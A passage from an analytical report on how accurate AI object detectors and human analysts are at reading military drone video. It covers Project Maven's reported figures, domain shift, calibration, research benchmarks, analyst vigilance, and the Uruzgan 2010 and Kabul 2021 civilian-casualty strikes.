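| Greyscale | 0.732 | 0.671 | 0.700 | 0.603 | 0.374 |
| Imitation thermal | 0.752 | 0.623 | 0.681 | 0.680 | 0.466 |
| Imitation night vision | 0.713 | 0.662 | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.484 |
| Fog and blur | 0.624 | 0.555 | 0.587 | 0.694 | 0.467 |

The thermal model could be described as 75, 62, 68 or 47 per cent accurate, depending on which measure is quoted. The ranking of the models also depends on the measure, since the greyscale model has the best F1 score and the worst mAP. The scores are poor evidence about infrared drone video because the pictures were stills and the "thermal" ones were ordinary photographs that the team had recoloured.

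### Maven's 80 per cent in 2017

Maven's 80 per cent accuracy figure dates from its first weeks in the field. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), analysts tried the algorithms in December 2017 on video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. The software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time after a few days, and about 80 per cent of the time after just over a week.

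In between, the team had revised the algorithm six times in about eight days. The team had trained the software on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, but the new location looked different. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, cited more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals as examples of such differences. The 80 per cent figure therefore describes software that engineers had just adjusted to one place. A unit using it somewhere new should have expected accuracy closer to the 60 per cent of the first days, and perhaps lower.

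Government Executive does not report the number of false alarms, the sample size or who judged the answers. "Identified correctly" most naturally means that the labels were right, which would not show how many people and cars the software missed altogether. If the team checked 100 separate objects, chance alone could move a score of 80 per cent by about eight points either way. With 1,000 objects, it could move the score by about two and a half points. Thousands of frames of the same parked car would count as little more than one object.

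Other accounts of Maven's early days give lower figures. Clarke and Shultz recalled an accuracy of about 50 per cent, and according to Manson's book, as Kraus relates it, more than half of the detections were wrong. That last figure is the clearest of the three because it refers to the software's own reports, so it means a precision below 50 per cent. It could still be consistent with the 80 per cent figure, since software that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and raises 90 false alarms fits both. Manson's remark to Hendrix that the early algorithms were "picking up everything" supports this reading, because a low detection threshold finds more vehicles but also raises more false alarms. But the accounts may refer to different trials, because the book places the early deployment in Somalia, and nobody has published the counts that would settle the question.

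The 2017 report establishes that the software improved quickly when engineers worked next to its users. It is weak support for claims about how much an analyst could leave to the software in 2017, and no support for claims about the models in use nine years later.

### Sixty per cent for Maven, 84 for soldiers

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises a 2024 Bloomberg report that compared Maven with human analysts. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84 per cent of the time. Maven was trained mostly on desert images, and its success rate dropped in other surroundings.

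Manson, who reported on the corps for Bloomberg, later gave lower figures in an interview with The Wire China. When US forces used the algorithms in the Philippines, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or less. In Ukraine the software could not recognise objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent before retraining raised them, though she did not say how far. The Ukrainian range reflects more than the effect of snow, because the models also failed on the tanks themselves. "Detection scores" could mean either the share of objects found or the software's confidence in the boxes it drew, which can be low even when the model is right.

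The published comparison between Maven and the soldiers is hard to interpret because it omits the types of object, the number of false alarms and the number of images. It also leaves unclear whether the soldiers and the software looked at the same pictures and how much time the soldiers had. The comparison may have little to do with drone video. The DeepLearning.AI summary describes Maven mainly as a system for analysing satellite data, and CSET's account of the corps's exercises also emphasises access to satellite images, although it quotes a general who mentions algorithms for full-motion video as well. Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles, so the 60 per cent figure may come from a version that the corps soon replaced.

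The 84 per cent figure is also a weak standard for comparison. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. A score from one Army corps does not provide that baseline for drone analysts in general.

Her sources also objected that the comparison is unfair to the software, because algorithms can search far more ground than people can and then pass what they find to a person to check. This objection is partly right. Suppose a soldier can examine 100 vehicles in the time the software takes to examine 10,000, and treat both percentages as recall. If every vehicle were a target, the soldier would find 84 and the software 6,000. But the software's advantage depends on how many false alarms it produces, which nobody has reported. If targets are rare, there could be more false alarms than people can check.

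The software could still help where a soldier is already looking, despite its lower score. If both percentages are recall, the soldier misses 16 per cent of objects and the software misses 40 per cent. If they also make their mistakes independently, both would miss the same object only 0.16 × 0.40 = 6.4 per cent of the time, and together they would find nearly 94 per cent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some objects, such as a truck under a camouflage net, are hard for both to detect. Taken at face value, the comparison is a good reason not to replace the soldier with the software, but a much weaker reason to stop using the software altogether.

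### What officials published in 2025 and 2026

No official recall or precision figure appears to be public for Maven's 2025 or 2026 drone-video models. Officials have published other figures, some of which are easy to mistake for measures of accuracy.

Another reported figure of 80 per cent measures speed. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) said that the latency of Maven's models, the delay while a model processes an image, had improved by 80 per cent in a year. An improvement of that size would cut a ten-second delay to two seconds. Whitworth called the speed of this step the best way to measure the agency's year. A faster model is not necessarily more accurate, and he gave no figure for how well the models tell combatants from non-combatants.

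He was more open about volume. In August 2024 he had declined to give the number of daily detections, but he now put it in the millions. If there were two million a day, a precision of 99 per cent, which would be extraordinary, would still leave 20,000 wrong detections a day.

In The Cipher Brief's interview *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Whitworth explained why success rates from everyday computer vision do not apply to his agency's satellite images. At an airport passport gate, a face fills about 80 per cent of the picture. The objects his agency looks for fill about 0.02 per cent of a satellite image, and their owners are trying to hide them. In a high-definition video frame, 0.02 per cent would be a square about 20 pixels wide.

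NGA claims on its website that Maven can tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", but gives no figure in its description of the programme. The agency's accreditation scheme assesses how developers work and does not provide a figure either. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one of them used in Maven, but Whitworth gave no score for either when announcing this.

Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the same agency, gives the most confident recent assessment. *Sensing the Threat* calls computer vision mature and says analysts treat it as merely advisory "even when models outperform human-only workflows". Pierson cites no test results for that claim, so it rests only on an experienced insider's judgment.

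Pierson notes that for general analysis it is often enough to know that an object is a tank, but someone choosing targets may need to know whether it is a Russian-designed T-72 or T-90. If software labels 90 of 100 tanks as tanks and gets the exact type right for 60, it is 90 per cent accurate for general analysis and 60 per cent accurate for choosing targets. Exact types are also harder to keep up with, because enemies modify their equipment and the labelled images go out of date. Pierson adds that there is little military doctrine on how to handle confidence scores, so an analyst who sees a score may have no agreed rule for using it.

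Manson (2026) reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that an official at the geospatial agency told her computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. These figures measure capacity, and accuracy matters more as capacity grows. If 5 per cent of targets are misidentified, there are five mistakes in 100 targets and 250 in 5,000. Manson describes AI as "a narrow, faulty tool" whose limits the military is still discovering.

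Her example from the Pacific shows that one successful demonstration proves little about an algorithm's accuracy rate, which also counts its failures. Since 2023 the military has collected a huge number of images of Chinese vessels, and it showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an algorithm recognising a Chinese destroyer. Yet she told The Wire China that accuracy at sea "is not where anyone would want it to be".

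Some critics have looked at the results of strikes instead. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This fairly challenges promises that AI will save lives, but it does not measure the detector's accuracy. Civilian deaths also depend on how many strikes a commander orders, how close they fall to homes and what risks the rules allow, so a change in deaths does not show whether the software became more or less precise.

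## Consistency: why performance changes with place, weather and sensor

An accuracy figure is an average over the test footage, so it can hide large differences between conditions. Suppose a fifth of the vehicles in a test stand in snow, and two detectors each find 80 per cent of all the vehicles. The first finds 80 per cent with or without snow, while the second finds 95 per cent on bare ground and only 20 per cent in snow. A unit that takes the second detector to northern Norway in January will miss four vehicles in five, and could not have predicted this from the 80 per cent figure.

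Uneven performance is most harmful when nobody knows where a detector fails. If analysts know that the second detector fails in snow, it may still be the better choice, because they can use it on bare ground, where it beats the first, and watch the snowy footage themselves.

### How domain shift arises in drone video

Domain shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. It lowers accuracy because training strengthens the model's reliance on any visual pattern that goes with a label, even if the pattern is not part of the object. If every truck in the training footage stands on pale sand beside a hard shadow, the model may come to depend on the sand and shadow as well as the truck's shape. Those cues are missing when a truck stands on dark mud under cloud. A person would still recognise it at once, but the model may give it a low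 score or miss it.

Height and camera angle have large effects. If a drone doubles its height without zooming in, a truck takes up a quarter as many pixels. From directly overhead, the truck's wheels and doors are hidden. In *The Gap Is in the Geometry*, Angelidis, Psiris and colleagues (2026) gathered results from 67 papers and looked for tests of the same methods under an easier and a harder condition. In 19 of the 21 comparisons they found, the typical score was lower under the harder condition. Across those 19 comparisons, 315 of the 318 methods or settings scored lower. The table gives some of the median results.

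| Change in conditions | Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Low to high altitude | Detecting vehicles | 27% |
| Side view to view from above | Detecting vehicles | 37% |
| Normal-sized to extremely small objects | Detecting objects | 34% |
| 15 to 120 metres' altitude | Recognising the same person again | 65% |
| Short to long videos | Following one object | 34% |
| 30 to 10 frames a second | Following one object | 89% |
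| Day to night | Following vehicles | 70% |
| Day to night | Detecting vehicles | 125% |

Performance may drop less in everyday use than in tests, because people who build test collections often want to expose weaknesses, as Angelidis and colleagues acknowledge. The effect of a condition such as height or darkness also varies, so an engineer cannot predict the score at one height by subtracting a standard amount from the score at another. In one collection of footage taken over the sea, detectors did best at the greatest height, probably because the camera angles and kinds of object also differed there. In another collection, darkness made vehicles easier to detect but harder to follow.

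The effect of size is easier to isolate. When annotators added labels to a set of aerial images for vehicles less than ten pixels across, scores for small vehicles fell to 70 per cent of their earlier level. The images were the same, and scores for the other 14 kinds of object barely changed.

Infrared video changes the picture more, because brightness represents heat. A truck that has just parked has a bright bonnet, but at dawn the same truck may be as cool as the road. Metal and soil warm and cool at different rates, so around sunrise and sunset a vehicle can briefly match the temperature of the ground and almost disappear from the image. Operators can also switch the display between showing hot objects as white or as black, which reverses every contrast. A detector trained only on daylight colour images has had no examples of these effects.

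Compressing video to send it to the analyst saves bandwidth but discards fine detail, such as a truck ten pixels long. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes staff of Ukraine's defence ministry, names streaming and compression as causes of poor images in combat footage. Analysing every frame also takes too much computing power, so systems like the one it describes process about five frames a second instead of 30. A vehicle can move so far across the picture between two of those frames that a simple tracker loses it.

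Terrain and season change both the object and its background. *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)* (2023) reports that snow hides many of the features detectors depend on, and that most detectors were trained on images of ordinary weather or artificial snow. This fits Maven's poor results in Ukrainian snow. Researchers have since used the dataset's 22 aerial videos from northern Sweden to test detectors in real winters. Winter footage is scarce even where winters are long. Of the 119 combat videos that Kostiv and colleagues collected to test their tracker, 86 per cent show summer, so a tracker could score well on them and still fail in winter.

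Military objects also change faster than buses or cars. Crews hang nets over vehicles, pile branches on them and weld cages above their turrets, and each addition changes the outline seen from the air. A detector will have no label for a new type of launcher. Engineers usually address such problems by collecting more pictures, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) points out that operational military data is poorer in quality than civilian data and covers far fewer environments. Outdoor trials in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) confirmed that opponents can also deceive aerial detectors.

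### The Air Force test and calibration

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test that combined several of these changes (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). An experimental target-recognition program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost straight above. On this second task it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, while its confidence was 90 per cent.

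The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test cannot show how much each contributed. Simpson gave round figures and did not say how many images were used, and Defense One mentions only sensor data, which may not have been video. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a trial of an experimental program. Simpson blamed the training data and did not want the Air Force to give up on such software. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls such systems brittle and attributes this to training data that contains too much of one viewpoint and too little of others. That imbalance is hard to avoid with Chinese or Russian missiles, because few people can photograph them from every side.

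For someone using the program, the 90 per cent is a bigger problem than the 25. A low score on a doubtful detection tells an analyst to look again. This works only if the detector is well calibrated. With perfect calibration, for every score *s*,

share of detections with score *s* that are correct = *s*

To measure how far a real detector falls short, testers sort its detections into bands by score. In each band they compare the average score with the share that were correct, and then they average the differences:

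calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |share correctᵦ − average scoreᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of detections in band *b* and *N* is the total. If all of the Air Force program's answers had fallen into one band, its calibration error would have been 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. An officer reading 100 of its reports would have expected 10 mistakes, but 75 would have been wrong. Raising the display threshold would have helped little unless correct answers scored higher than wrong ones.

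Calibration is separate from accuracy. A program that is right a quarter of the time and gives scores of about 0.25 is a poor detector with good calibration, and analysts can use it safely because they will check everything. Conversely, a detector can be well calibrated over Arizona and badly calibrated over Estonia. Its last step converts a raw number *z*, which reflects how strongly the image matches the patterns for a label, into a score:

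*s* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

This formula does not measure whether the image resembles the training images, so an unfamiliar scene can receive a high score if it strongly matches the pattern for a missile by chance.

Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing *z* by a positive constant *T*, which they choose so that the scores fit the results on a set of labelled images. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75. The correction takes little computation, but it holds only for conditions like those in the labelled set. It also leaves a positive *z* positive, so a yes-or-no score of 0.90 always stays above 0.50. No choice of *T* could have lowered such scores to the 25 per cent that the Air Force observed.

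### Detectors on unfamiliar ground

Published research, mostly on still images, gives better measurements than Simpson's anecdote. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ten years' work, reports that one standard detector's performance fell by 50 per cent when researchers moved it from ordinary photographs to drone images. Another's fell by 30 per cent on pictures of tiny, distant people. Both detectors date from the 2010s, and the image collections contain different objects, so the figures reflect other differences as well as the change in viewpoint.

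Vehicle detectors can score lower in a new place even when the task and image resolution stay the same. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, tested this in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*. They labelled small vehicles in aerial photographs of Selwyn in New Zealand and of Utah, where each pixel covered 12.5 centimetres of ground. Four detectors trained on the New Zealand images had an average precision of between 53 and 63 out of 100 when tested on Utah. Detectors trained on other parts of Utah scored at least 25.7 points higher. Utah has sand and rock where Selwyn has neat streets, and more of the vehicles in Utah were off-road models.

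Tests of landmine detectors gave a similar result. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 versions of detectors on low-altitude images of two kinds of replica mine. The best average precision was 0.908 on images from Italy, which resembled the training set, but 0.799 on images from the United States, which had different slopes, distances and viewpoints. The detector that scored best on the American images found only 67.5 per cent of the mines in them. A different detector scored best on the Italian images, so a buyer who relied on that test would have chosen the wrong one for the American conditions.

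Their work also shows that labeling errors can distort such tests. In the original version of the American images, somebody had swapped the codes for the two kinds of mine. Correcting the codes raised the average score of one family of detectors by about 25 points, so the apparently severe failure to cope with new ground was partly a clerical error. A commander who reads of a collapse in accuracy therefore has reason to ask whether anyone checked the labels.

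It is useful to know which conditions make a detector fail, but this is hard to learn from real image collections because conditions often occur together. For example, all the industrial pictures may date from winter. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) addressed this by generating 5,453 aerial images in which they could vary the scene, season and weather separately. They then tested three detectors, each trained separately on three collections. Urban scenes lowered the score in all nine cases and industrial scenes in seven. The weaknesses broadly matched those found with real images. The team tested only colour pictures taken from straight above, and left infrared and slanting views, which are common in drone video, to future work.

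### Vision-language models on aerial images

Early tests of vision-language models gave very poor results, although these models have no fixed list of labels and so might be expected to cope better with unfamiliar objects. When Fang and colleagues asked six of them to locate cars in the Utah photographs, no model had more than about 9 per cent of its boxes correct, compared with 64 to 72 per cent for the team's adapted detectors. The six included Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which Google has long since replaced.

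More recent tests ask questions about aerial scenes. On one of them, in *Embodied-BenchClaw* (2026), models averaged 65.4 per cent with the image and 29.8 per cent without it, so they were not merely guessing from the wording. Angelidis and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in a model's parameters alone typically added only 3.4 points on peer-reviewed aerial tests. On one of those tests, the best openly available model scored 19 points below people. Training on suitable aerial examples helped more. It raised one small model's score from 47 to 74 per cent overall and from 26 to 75 per cent at counting, though it barely improved its answers about the drone's own position and view.

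Researchers have little data on how these models compare with people on moving drone footage. Angelidis and colleagues audited 20 aerial tests and found none that used video and gave both human and random-guess scores for every task.

Language models can also be inconsistent on the same input. A detector normally returns the same boxes each time it processes the same frame, but a language model may answer the same question differently a minute later because it chooses its words partly at random. Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that people find easy, about half of them involving images. They arranged the questions in groups of four close variants and ran each question six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but the average dropped to 86 per cent when the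 researchers required four correct answers in a row on all four variants.

Small differences between models on a single try became large under the stricter consistency score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on consistency. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. The most common faults were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects, both of which matter in drone analysis. Giving a model longer to reason helped little with pictures. For Gemini 4 Carbon, a high reasoning setting raised the consistency score from 55 to 97.5 per cent in mathematics, but only from 67 to 70 per cent in vision.

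The percentages show that a model's score on a single try is a poor guide to how often it will answer a question correctly on every try. They do not predict performance at a ground station, because the pictures were not drone video and the team deliberately kept questions that some model had already failed. The best current model was far more consistent on images than the rest, at 90 per cent, so the weakness is shrinking.

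### Why more frames may not help

A drone can film one truck for minutes, but a detector's mistakes may not average out over that time unless they are independent. Suppose the detector takes ten independent looks at the truck, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right. All ten will be right only 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). A majority vote, however, fails only if at least five of the ten looks are wrong, which happens about once in 16,000 times.

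Neighbouring frames, however, are nearly copies of one another. They show the truck from almost the same angle, under the same net and through the same haze. If shared causes like these produce all of the 5 per cent of errors, every frame is wrong for five trucks in 100 and right for the rest, so the vote is right 95 per cent of the time, the same as a single frame. More generally, if a shared cause makes most of the frames wrong for a proportion *c* of the objects, adding frames cannot raise the vote's accuracy above 1 − *c*.

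The results from Kelly and colleagues show that errors can be far from independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try. With independent errors, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 70 per cent of the time, but it did so 92.4 per cent of the time because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it tended to get wrong repeatedly. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, which voting cannot fix. The other half came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries, where voting would often help.

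A second model is not a fully independent check either. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that variant, and 11 wrong answers on the other three variants combined.

Some errors last only a moment, and Kostiv and colleagues rely on their tracker to filter those out. For errors that persist, a view from another side or through another kind of sensor gives more independent evidence than another minute of the same view. But software has to be able to combine the views. In one set of tests that Angelidis and colleagues cite, vision-language models were less accurate with two views than with the better single view in 15 of 20 cases.

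### What the remedies achieve

Training on labelled images from the place where the system will be used has the best record. It added at least 25.7 points in Utah, and in 2017 revisions at the front raised Maven's performance from about 60 to 80 per cent in just over a week. But a force entering a new country has the least local footage on the first day, when its analysts may need the most help.

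Engineers need relatively few extra images if they choose them well. After finding the kinds of scene that the detectors handled poorly, Panev and colleagues added about 2,000 real images of each to training sets that held tens of thousands or more. Average precision rose by 1 to 13 points. They measured these gains on their generated images, so the gains on real ones could be smaller. Collecting more data without selecting it carefully can waste money or do harm. When the team added the same number of randomly chosen images instead, two of the three detectors got worse on most kinds of scene.

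Labelling is also getting faster. The same team used two vision-language models to propose boxes and asked people only to accept or reject them. This takes about one second per box, compared with 26 seconds to draw one. People rejected about 40 per cent of the proposals for the generated images, so the human check was still necessary.

Synthetic images help when local labels are missing. Fang and colleagues used an image generator to produce labelled images that resembled Utah, then retrained their New Zealand detectors on them.

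| Detector | Trained on New Zealand only | Retrained with synthetic Utah images | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 53.1 | 69.3 | 16.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 63.2 | 68.8 | 5.6 |
| YOLOv8 | 62.9 | 75.4 | 12.5 |
| ViTDet | 55.7 | 72.0 | 16.3 |

These gains are substantial, but every detector closed less than two-thirds of the gap between itself and one trained locally. The method also needed real photographs of Utah that people had sorted by whether they showed vehicles, so it offers little for a place that nobody has photographed. Five rival methods tried to adapt the detectors using unlabelled Utah photographs, and all five made them less accurate.

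Drone video comes with data on the aircraft's position and the camera's direction, which can also help. Angelidis and colleagues report an experiment in which engineers used records of altitude, angle and weather during training. Average precision rose by 12 points at night but by less than 2 at high altitude. Cutting each picture into tiles and searching them separately added nearly 6 points for small objects without any retraining, but it also multiplies the number of images to process, which is a problem for an agency short of computing power.

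The remaining option is to accept that a detector will sometimes fail and to warn the analyst when the input is unfamiliar. One technique runs the same image through the network many times, each time with a random part of the network switched off. If the answers disagree, the software flags the result as uncertain. Lekhak and colleagues describe a trial on explosive ordnance in which this technique flagged unreliable answers for noisy and ambiguous images. The trial used simulated data, and they consider it unresolved how useful the technique would be under real changes of place and weather. It would also give no warning if every run gave the same wrong answer.

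A simpler alarm could compare the flight data with the heights, angles, seasons and regions in the training set, and alert the analyst when the drone leaves that range. It might have caught the change of angle in Simpson's test, though it would miss a new kind of camouflage. For the alarm to be informative, engineers would need results broken down by condition. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, found that some Pentagon programmes have excellent measures of their own, but saw no sign of department-wide measures that a commander could use to predict an algorithm's accuracy in the field.

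## How accurate human analysts are

Officers who require a person to confirm a detector's output assume that the person interprets video accurately. General Holmes used his own analysts as the standard in 2019, although Maven's team had no measured baseline for human performance. The available evidence suggests that people miss many of the objects in moving video, get worse within half an hour, and can watch a scene for hours without correcting a wrong idea about it.

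### Watching a screen for a long time

In 1948 the psychologist N. H. Mackworth showed that people who watch for brief, occasional signals miss more of them as time passes. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the research since then in *The vigilance decrement*. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to concentrate had no effect. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. It is larger when people have to follow several things at once. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study of a monotonous task in which detection fell by 15 per cent in 30 minutes.

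Psychologists disagree about the cause. A tired watcher may become worse at telling targets from everything else, or may see as well as before but want more evidence before reporting anything. They separate the two with a measure of sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Suppose an analyst starts a shift by reporting 84 per cent of targets and 2 per cent of harmless objects, so *d′* is about 3.05. An hour later the analyst reports only 70 per cent of targets. If false alarms have fallen to 0.6 per cent, *d′* is unchanged and the analyst has only become more cautious, so a supervisor could ask the analyst to report doubtful sightings too. If false alarms are still at 2 per cent, *d′* has dropped to about 2.6 and the analyst needs a rest. Klein and Feltmate add that watchers may stop paying attention for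 a while, which reduces both hits and false alarms and is hard to distinguish from the other causes.

In another experiment, targets appeared in 2 to 36 per cent of displays. People found a larger share of the targets when targets were common, but also raised more false alarms. When targets are rare, people tend to stop reporting them. Rarity also causes problems for software, because a detector with a fixed threshold then produces mostly false alarms.

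These results do not apply directly to a ground station. Laboratory signals often last a moment, while a truck may stay on screen for minutes and an analyst can rewind the video. Analysts also work in teams. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes a screening team in which one video analyst watched the screen while another typed up the findings, and two screeners sent these to the drone crew by text chat. But drone crews commonly work eight-hour shifts, and no public study appears to have measured how many objects trained analysts miss over that time.

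### Several videos at once

The Air Force Research Laboratory tested how well people find targets in video from small drones. For *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles*, Carretta, Patzek and colleagues (2009) recruited staff at an air base in Ohio and varied how many videos each person watched at once. In the first experiment, 24 people looked for objects such as tanks and missile launchers in one-minute clips while also counting every man-made object they saw. In the second, 18 people searched five-minute simulated videos, each with 250 parked vehicles, for ten sport-utility vehicles with an open tailgate. In the third, 16 people watched real five-minute videos.

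| Experiment | Videos watched at once | Targets found | False alarms per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real one-minute clips | 1, 2 or 4 | about 75% in each case | 1.4, 2.2 and 4.8 |
| Simulated five-minute videos | 1, 2 or 4 | 97.5%, 96.0% and 90.8% | very few |
| Real five-minute videos | 1 or 4 | 78% and 68% | 1.4 and 2.6 |

Even with one real video to watch, people missed more than a fifth of the targets. False alarms in the first experiment rose roughly in line with the amount of footage, so the rate per video hardly changed from about ten an hour with one video. In the third experiment, the share of targets found dropped from 78 to 68 per cent, but this is weaker evidence about workload because people saw different videos in the two conditions. Their average confidence in the targets they reported barely changed, from about 4.4 to 4.3 out of 5.

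People may have done so much better on the simulated videos partly because those videos had no interference or compression. Human accuracy, like a detector's, depends on the footage. These percentages don't estimate how accurate professional analysts are, because the participants were ordinary base employees, the drones flew at only 150 to 175 feet, and nobody watched for longer than five minutes at a stretch. Trained analysts might do better on the same clips, but they have to keep watching for much longer.

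### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Two strikes that killed civilians show a different weakness. In both, people saw much of what was there but misunderstood it. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, analyses the transcripts attached to Major General Timothy McHale's official investigation of the earlier strike.

Before dawn, US special forces and Afghan troops landed near a village in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province to look for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack them. A gunship crew then noticed three vehicles a few miles to the north, heading towards the village. Only their presence in the area linked the vehicles to the radio calls, but the soldier directing aircraft from the ground immediately said that "those vehicles are bad" and then asked a Predator drone crew to look for weapons.

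The crew flew the drone from Nevada while screeners in Florida watched the same video. At 5:37 the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle. The crew swore and doubted the report, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. When the passengers got out to pray, the pilot took it as proof that they were Taliban: "This is definitely it, this is their force." By about 6:30 both the crew and the screeners had identified two weapons.

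At 7:38 the pilot told the controller that the screeners had counted 21 men of military age, no women and two "possible" children. The screeners' original report had not included the word "possible". Within two minutes everyone had agreed to call the children adolescents, and the controller said that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon is just as dangerous. The three vehicles had driven west for almost three hours and were 21 kilometres from the village when helicopters destroyed them all at 8:46.

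The passengers were unarmed civilians from the Hazara minority, who had travelled together in the dark because they feared the Taliban. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Observers first reported seeing women six minutes after the attack.

Nobody identified the women in more than three hours of watching, although someone remarked on men wearing jewellery "like a girl". The crew and the screeners both mistakenly reported seeing rifles. These errors were at least partly failures to see, but the more serious errors were in interpretation. The crew explained the lack of visible weapons by supposing that the men had hidden them under their clothes, and took a drive away from the troops as an attempt to outflank them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command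 posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), McHale found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that this was not an attacking force, and called their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional".

A detector that could reliably tell women and children from men might have made the presence of women and children harder to dismiss. Maven's early models could not do this, and a child in the back of a truck may cover only a few pixels. In any case, the screeners had reported a child three hours before the strike, so the crew already had the most important warning a detector could have given. McHale's investigation concluded that passing on the screeners' assessments could have prevented the strike. Holder largely agrees, but shows that the controller responded to hearing about children by asking whether they were old enough to fight.

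Software could have helped more with the rifles. If a good detector had found no weapons in four hours of video, someone might have questioned the two sightings. But a poor detector could have mistaken the same shadow or stick for a rifle and seemed to confirm the sightings. The commander was also unclear about where the vehicles were and which way they were going. A tracker that plotted the vehicles and the troops on a map would have shown the distance between them growing, but a person would still have had to conclude that the vehicles were leaving.

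### Kabul, 29 August 2021

A bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. Three days later, a US strike cell, the team that chooses and attacks targets, was trying to prevent another attack. In the previous 36 hours, the cell and commanders at the airport had received more than 60 intelligence reports of imminent threats. According to several, the Islamic State's Afghan branch would use a white Toyota Corolla. General Kenneth McKenzie (2021), the head of US Central Command, described what followed at a press briefing.

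At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived at a compound that the Americans were watching with up to six Reaper drones. Men collected a bag there and drove off. Over the next eight hours the strike cell followed the car to an office and saw its occupants unload bags and jugs. Later it saw several men load the boot with what the cell took to be explosives. At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. The strike cell could see two men, and at 4:53 a missile hit the car.

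The driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed three men and seven children. McKenzie said that the cell reviewed the footage after reports of civilian deaths and found a few partly hidden figures briefly visible in the courtyard.

The analysts failed to see those figures. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that a later investigation by the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before launch. A person detector could most plausibly have saved lives at this point, because an alert marking more than two people in the courtyard might have stopped the launch if it had reached somebody in time. But partly hidden people who appear briefly are among the hardest for a detector to find, and a tracker that waits for several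 matching frames may discard them as momentary errors.

The strike cell had misread the car all day. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributes the mistake to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The cell expected a white Corolla carrying explosives, so it interpreted ordinary cargo as explosives. Even if a detector had correctly labelled the car, the men, the bags and the jugs in every frame, the cell could still have made the same mistake, and the labels might even have made the car seem to match the intelligence more closely.

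Officials took the large fireball after the missile hit as further evidence of explosives in the car. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was still citing secondary explosions four days later, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why no one was punished for fatally flawed US airstrike*. Central Command later concluded that a propane tank behind the car had most likely caused the fireball.

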